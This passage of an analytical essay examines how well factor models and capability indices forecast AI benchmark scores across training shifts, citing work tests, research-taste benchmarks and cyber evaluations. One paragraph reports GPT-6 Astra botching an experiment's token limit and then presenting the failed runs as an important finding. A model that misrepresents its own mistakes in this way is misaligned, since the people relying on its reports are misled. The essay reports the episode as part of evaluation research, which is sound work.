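Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted all 84 models by date and divided them into thirds. They trained BenchPress on either the oldest or the middle third, then predicted scores for models in the newest third from three seed scores each. Predictions were better with the middle third, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002).

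This comparison captures the shift to reasoning models more fully than the 27-target test does. The oldest third ends in February 2025 and includes only a handful of reasoning models, while the newest third consists entirely of them. Part of the improvement could therefore come from training on models that were built with similar methods.

However, the middle third is also closer to the newest models in general capability, and its models were probably tested on more of the same benchmarks. Either difference could improve predictions even if every loading and intercept had stayed the same. To separate these explanations, a researcher could train BenchPress on two sets of models from the same months, one with reasoning models and one without, matched for general capability and for the benchmarks they were tested on.

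Another experiment suggests that accurate prediction depends mainly on having models similar to the target. When the researchers removed every model whose scores correlated at 0.95 or more with the target's, predictions got worse. They concede that BenchPress can't reliably predict a model with an unusual profile and no close neighbour in the matrix. They also consider Ruan and colleagues' method better suited to predicting a much stronger model from weaker ones alone.

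So the method is least reliable when a new kind of model first appears, which is when evaluators most want to know what it can do. Later predictions may improve quickly. In the researchers' August 2026 update, which covers 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error in predicting randomly hidden scores was 4.4 points, about the same as before. But they warn that although two dimensions describe the current matrix, a third could emerge.

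### Judging reasoning models by older standards

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested a different kind of prediction across the same shift. It examined whether one can still tell models apart once they all get a benchmark's questions right, using transcripts (the full records of how models reached their answers) instead of scores.

The researchers sorted models into six-month periods and used each period's models as references for the next. A question counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly. They used item response theory to measure every model's capability on the remaining, harder questions, then tried to predict that capability from correct answers to the saturated questions alone.

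The most accurate method used a language model as a judge. It read two correct transcripts and chose the one it thought came from the more capable model. Comparisons between reference models, whose capabilities were known, showed how sensitive the judge was to real differences. A new model's capability then followed from how often the judge preferred it:

new model's capability = reference model's capability + log-odds of preferring the new model ÷ sensitivity

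For example, suppose the judge prefers a new model to a reference model in 80 per cent of comparisons, a log-odds of 1.4. If the sensitivity is 0.8, the new model is about 1.7 units more capable than the reference model. The final prediction combined such estimates from several reference models and benchmarks. It gave more weight to the more precise estimates and moved the result slightly towards the reference models' average.

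The method worked well for models from late 2025 and early 2026, with an average squared error of 0.26 across science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. Assuming that every new model had the average capability of the reference models produced an error of 1.37.

Predictions based on older models failed badly in mathematics in early 2025, when the reference models were from late 2024 and five of the eight new models were reasoning models. The mean squared error was 0.24 for the three non-reasoning models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The predictions for the reasoning models were all too low, by 2.1 to 3.0 units, which is more than the gap of about 1.8 units between the weakest and strongest late-2024 models. Across all eight new models, predicting the older models' average each time would have been slightly more accurate, with an error of 3.41 instead of 3.97.

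Long, meandering reasoning may have lowered the judge's scores, but that would explain only about half of the error. When the researchers hid the reasoning text, the error for the five models fell to 3.37, but with so few models this improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.16).

The reasoning models were also better at mathematics than any of the references, while the three non-reasoning models were close to the references' range. The failure could therefore have come from predicting beyond that range. But in the later periods, the judge's errors didn't grow as new models moved further ahead of the references, which weakens this explanation.

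Some of the failure was specific to the judge. Averaging the predictions of three judges lowered the overall mathematics error in early 2025 from 3.97 to 2.75, which beat the baseline of assigning the old average. The single judge also beat that baseline in science in the same period, with an error of 0.65 against 1.16. It did worse than the baseline in mathematics again in early 2026, when there was no comparable change in training, so such failures can occur without a new training paradigm.

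A simpler method, which predicted capability from features such as transcript length and the frequency of hedging words, did far worse. In early 2025 its squared error reached 38 in science and 578 in mathematics, probably because reasoning models wrote much more than any model in the data used to fit it. An equation that works well for older models can fail badly when one of its inputs suddenly changes.

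The study tested judgements of transcripts, not factor loadings. To measure capability, the researchers gave each question the same difficulty and slope for all models, old and new. They therefore assumed measurement invariance on the benchmarks and could not have detected its failure. The relationship between how a model writes and how capable it is changed in early 2025, but a benchmark's relationship with the general factor could have stayed the same.

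The study also found that predictions were worse when the reference models and the predicted models were further apart in time. In science, the researchers predicted early-2026 models with an error of 0.25 using references from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025, and 10.39 with those from 2023. Predictions from late-2024 references, which predate most reasoning models, still beat the baseline of using those references' average. The error also depended on the time gap when the researchers predicted older models from newer ones.

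### Forecasts made before a model exists

BenchPress uses a few scores from the new model. Forecasters who want to know what AI will achieve next year have no such scores, so they must also predict how capable the best models will be by then.

Forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record, but they have tended to be too low. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

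In March 2025, Todd argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra compute at answering time and better agent scaffolds would all keep producing progress through 2028, and so far they have. But Todd's figures for what AI could do by the end of 2026 if trends continued were also too cautious.

Forecasters surveyed about AI progress in 2025 predicted most benchmark scores closely. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the actual result was 40.7. The exception was Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

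A missed forecast on one benchmark can't show whether models' general capability rose faster than expected or cybersecurity improved faster than other skills. Seed scores would help to tell which happened. The old equation can be used to predict a model's Cybench score from its results in other subjects. If the prediction is close to the actual score, the forecasters mainly misjudged the pace of general progress. If it is much too low, the relationship between cybersecurity and the other benchmarks has probably changed.

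## What can past factors say about abilities not yet tested?

Factors estimated on past models can predict a new model's scores on familiar benchmarks, but they are little help with an ability that no model has been tested on. Predicting a score with the factor equation requires the model's factor value and the task's loading and intercept. The forecast becomes less reliable as more of these numbers are guessed rather than estimated from scores.

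### Three forecasts, from easiest to hardest

| Forecast | What existing scores can supply | What the forecaster must assume |
|---|---|---|
| A new model on a known benchmark | The loading and intercept, from older models; the factor value, from the new model's seed scores | The new model follows the old equation |
| Known models on a new benchmark | The factor values; a rough loading and intercept, once a few models have taken the benchmark | The remaining models follow the same line as those few |
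| A future model on a new kind of task | Past trends in factor values | The future factor value, the loading, the intercept, and that no extra factor matters |

A loading is the slope of a line through models' scores, so a task has no loading until someone has scored models on it. A forecaster can borrow a loading from benchmarks that look similar, but existing scores can't show whether the new task really resembles them. Existing benchmarks are also a skewed sample of possible tasks. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, most benchmarks so far have covered fairly narrow tasks, such as fixing bugs and solving mathematics problems.

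A few scores on a new benchmark can give a useful estimate of how other models will score only if the tested models are far enough apart in capability. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 nano has an index value of 138.8 and scores 8 per cent on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini has an index value of 142.0 and scores 19 per cent. If FrontierMath were new and only these two models had been tested on it, a line through their scores on the index's logistic scale would predict 75 per cent for a model with an index value of 150. But rerunning a test can easily change a score by two points. If the two scores had been 10 and 17 per cent, the prediction would be 49 per cent, and if they had been 6 and 21 per cent, it would be 91 per cent.

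A new benchmark can also be too hard to show how scores rise with ability. ARC-AGI-3, which is unrelated to the ARC science questions, tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar games. R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark launched. Stronger and weaker models had almost the same score, so an analyst would have estimated a loading close to zero. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With software that preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9 per cent, so a forecast for a task like this has to specify the tools as well as the model.

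*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast how models several years away will score on tests hard enough to challenge them, because nobody has built those tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, partly avoids this problem by rating tasks according to how long they take people. This gives a rough difficulty even for untested tasks, but not a factor loading. The rating can also mislead when a task is quick for people but hard for models, as many visual questions are.

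### Errors in either direction

The four-benchmark example shows how a forecast can fail even on familiar benchmarks. If a new model has a factor value of 1 and has also had the training that adds two standard deviations in mathematics and code, its expected scores are 0.9 on knowledge and reading and 2.9 on mathematics and code. The table shows the scores an evaluator would predict from data on older models alone.

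| Seed scores | Predicted benchmark | Prediction | Expected score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics 2.9 | Knowledge | 2.35 | 0.9 | +1.45 |
| Mathematics 2.9, code 2.9 | Knowledge | 2.60 | 0.9 | +1.70 |
| Knowledge 0.9 | Mathematics | 0.73 | 2.9 | −2.17 |
| Knowledge 0.9, reading 0.9 | Mathematics | 0.81 | 2.9 | −2.09 |
| Knowledge 0.9, mathematics 2.9 | Reading | 1.70 | 0.9 | +0.80 |
| Knowledge 0.9, mathematics 2.9 | Code | 1.70 | 2.9 | −1.20 |

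With one seed, the prediction is the seed score times the old correlation of 0.81. An evaluator who tested only mathematics would greatly overestimate the model's knowledge. Testing only knowledge would lead to the opposite error, a large underestimate of the model's mathematics. Underestimating is the worse mistake when the untested skill is dangerous.

Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Adding code to mathematics makes the prediction for knowledge worse, because two high scores look like stronger evidence of a high factor value. Testing knowledge and mathematics together gives smaller errors and lets an evaluator compare the two scores. Among older models, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.62, so a gap of 2.0 or more should occur in only about one model in 800. An evaluator who saw such a gap would have good reason to distrust the old equation.

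The evaluator gets that warning only if one of the seeds tests something close to the skill that changed. For an untested ability, the evaluator knows neither the size nor the direction of the error.

### Equal on the index, unequal at work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether six leading models could do its staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The 11 tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Each model's score was the share of requirements it met from a list that Epoch would also apply to an employee, so a score below 100 per cent meant that a person would have to revise the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65 per cent. The tie agreed well with the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the two models were only two points apart.

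The agreement did not last. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on the index. None of the six models in this round met the standard for employees.

A gap that large seems more likely to reflect a real difference in skills than a steep loading. The gap is 0.9 in log-odds, so if the two models were really one index point apart, the slope would have to be about 0.9 per point, roughly three times the slope implied by the two FrontierMath scores above. Chance may also have added to the gap. If there were again about 11 tasks, and the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the true average gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points.

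The results also don't show that Claude models have more of a general "real-work" ability, because another benchmark of professional work had a different winner. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, despite its poor results in software engineering.

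Narrower factors might have predicted part of this. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The relative weakness in software seems to have carried over to GPT-6.2 Astra. A software index is obviously useful for predicting scores on a new software benchmark, but neither index clearly applies to designing a graphic or planning a research project.

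The models did worst on open-ended tasks like these. In one of them, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues describe how it then presented these failures as an important finding about those models rather than a mistake in the set-up. A test with a fixed list of correct answers would probably not reveal this weakness.

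### An ability barely above chance

Judging research proposals is another open-ended task on which models have done badly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Such questions have no answer key, so they compared the models' choices with those of experienced researchers. Anthropic explains that the project concentrated on cases where these experts agreed, because people often disagree about research. The experts discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark kept only judgements in which they had strong confidence.

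Human experts would agree with these labels an estimated 77 per cent of the time. In August 2026, the best model matched them 60 per cent of the time.

With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 per cent 95 per cent of the time. So even the best result is hard to distinguish from luck, especially since it was the highest of many results. If all the models were close to guessing, the task's loading among them could be zero.

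The loading might not stay at zero. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were also flat at first and later rose sharply. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that the test drew too little effort from both people and models, because the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little and could not search the web. Giving the same models more time and a search tool would show whether this matters. Until then, a high index value is poor evidence that a model can choose good research projects.

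### Forecasting the factor itself

A forecast for a future model also needs an estimate of that model's factor value. Forecasters usually get one by extending a past trend, but the pace of improvement may have changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

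Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In the second case, some of the difference between companies would come from preparation for benchmark tasks, which the index counts as general capability.

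These uncertainties multiply. Suppose an index had been rising by 10 points a year. At 1.9 times that speed, it would rise by 19 points in the next year, with a range of 11 to 29 points for speeds of 1.1 to 2.9 times. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. If the same relationship held here, time horizons would grow about 14-fold in a year, with a range of 5-fold to 56-fold. A forecaster would also have to guess the loading and intercept of any new task.

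The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. METR is uncertain how these scores relate to broader real-world ability, and it has seen the two diverge before. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes code by AI agents that often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Progress could double in speed on tasks with clear answers and be much slower on tasks like those in *TASTE*. Outsiders also can't check the main estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

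### Are factors still worth using?

Factors remain useful partly because they need only about five of a new model's scores to predict its other scores on familiar benchmarks, usually to within five or six points. An evaluator with a limited budget can use these predictions to decide which tests to run first.

Past factors also provide a baseline. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks is surprising only because their index scores are so close. Without those scores, researchers might simply conclude that one model was better. When a prediction fails, researchers know where to look for an ability that no longer correlates with the rest.

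Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes a strong case for caution. The index measures how well models tend to score on benchmarks, which is related to ability but not identical to it. Its units also depend on assuming that every benchmark follows an S-shaped curve of the same basic form, although other curves can fit the scores just as well. Lewis accepts that a higher score usually indicates a better model, but ten points near the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as ten points lower down.

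This objection applies more to long-range forecasts than to predictions for a familiar benchmark. When predicting a familiar benchmark, the analyst converts the factor value straight back into a score, so the units largely cancel out. But the choice of scale can affect a forecast that extends the index several years ahead, because a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another.

Lewis's other main objection is that designers make benchmarks to separate the current and next generations of models, so a change in designers' habits could make progress seem to speed up or slow down. As a small example, Epoch removed a chart-making task from its work test once Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably in most attempts. That was sensible for a test of what AI still can't do, but it means the average score will understate progress over time.

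On balance, the case for using factors to forecast abilities is good when there are relevant scores to check them against, but it is weak for new abilities and weakest where a mistake would be dangerous.

### A forecasting procedure

An evaluator should start with seed scores on each side of any suspected split. If a developer has used a lot of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, the seeds should include at least one benchmark in those subjects and one well outside them, such as factual knowledge. The evaluator can then check whether the difference between the scores would be unusual among older models. If so, predictions within each side are safer than predictions across the split. In the four-benchmark example, the old equation uses the new model's mathematics score to predict a code score of 2.35, which is 0.55 too low. The error was 1.45 when the same seed was used to predict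 the knowledge score.

After a change of method, the analyst should refit the equation as soon as enough new models have scores. Estimating a new intercept takes only a few models. With five that were trained the same way and tested on all four benchmarks, an analyst could estimate the two-standard-deviation gain in mathematics to within about half a standard deviation. This assumes that the knowledge and reading equations have not changed, and the analyst would need to justify that assumption from what is known about the training. Estimating a new loading takes more models, with widely varying capability.

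Until then, prediction intervals should be wider. If past changes in training have typically shifted intercepts by a certain amount, the analyst can add this to the ordinary prediction error:

new spread = √(old spread² + typical shift²)

In the example, the ordinary spread when predicting one benchmark from another is 0.59. Allowing for a typical shift of one standard deviation would raise it to 1.16. The 90 per cent interval for knowledge, predicted from mathematics, would widen from 1.4–3.3 to 0.4–4.3, enough to include the expected score of 0.9. The interval for mathematics, predicted from knowledge, would reach only 2.6, still below the expected score of 2.9, because the training gain was twice the typical shift. Wider intervals therefore help when changes are about as large as past ones, but not when they are unusually large.

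An analyst can choose the typical shift by checking how large the old equation's errors were after an earlier change in training methods. For example, when reasoning models were new, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method had errors about 40 per cent larger for them than for other models released in the same months.

Intervals should also widen when a model nears the top of the available tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an extreme example. It estimates how long a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning. The model scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the benchmarks, and the estimate of 7.2 hours had an interval that started at 13 minutes and had no upper limit.

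For dangerous abilities, evaluators should test the model directly, because models that differ only slightly in general capability can differ greatly in what they can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a route for an attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models could find and exploit a way in by themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports the results alongside those of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The index values come from Lee's analysis, which predates GPT-6.2 Astra.

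| Model | Epoch index | Tests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 11 (an infrastructure fault stopped the 12th) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 12 of 12 |

On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a lead of four index points would raise a model's score from 50 to only about 60 per cent. Here the success rate went from zero to nearly 100 per cent. One possible reason is that an attack succeeds only if the model gets many steps right in a row. If an attack takes 20 steps, a model that gets each one right 80 per cent of the time will complete it in about 1 per cent of attempts, while a model that gets each one right 99 per cent of the time will complete it in 82 per cent.

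A test of one dangerous ability can't replace a test of another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biology compared with earlier models, and no clear step up. Tests also need to account for safeguards, because a model that refuses a task can look like one that can't do it. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and SecureBio's tests included a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. Evaluators need to repeat these tests whenever a model is substantially stronger or its training has changed, since GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure on Zero Energy would have been a very poor guide to GPT-6 Astra's performance.
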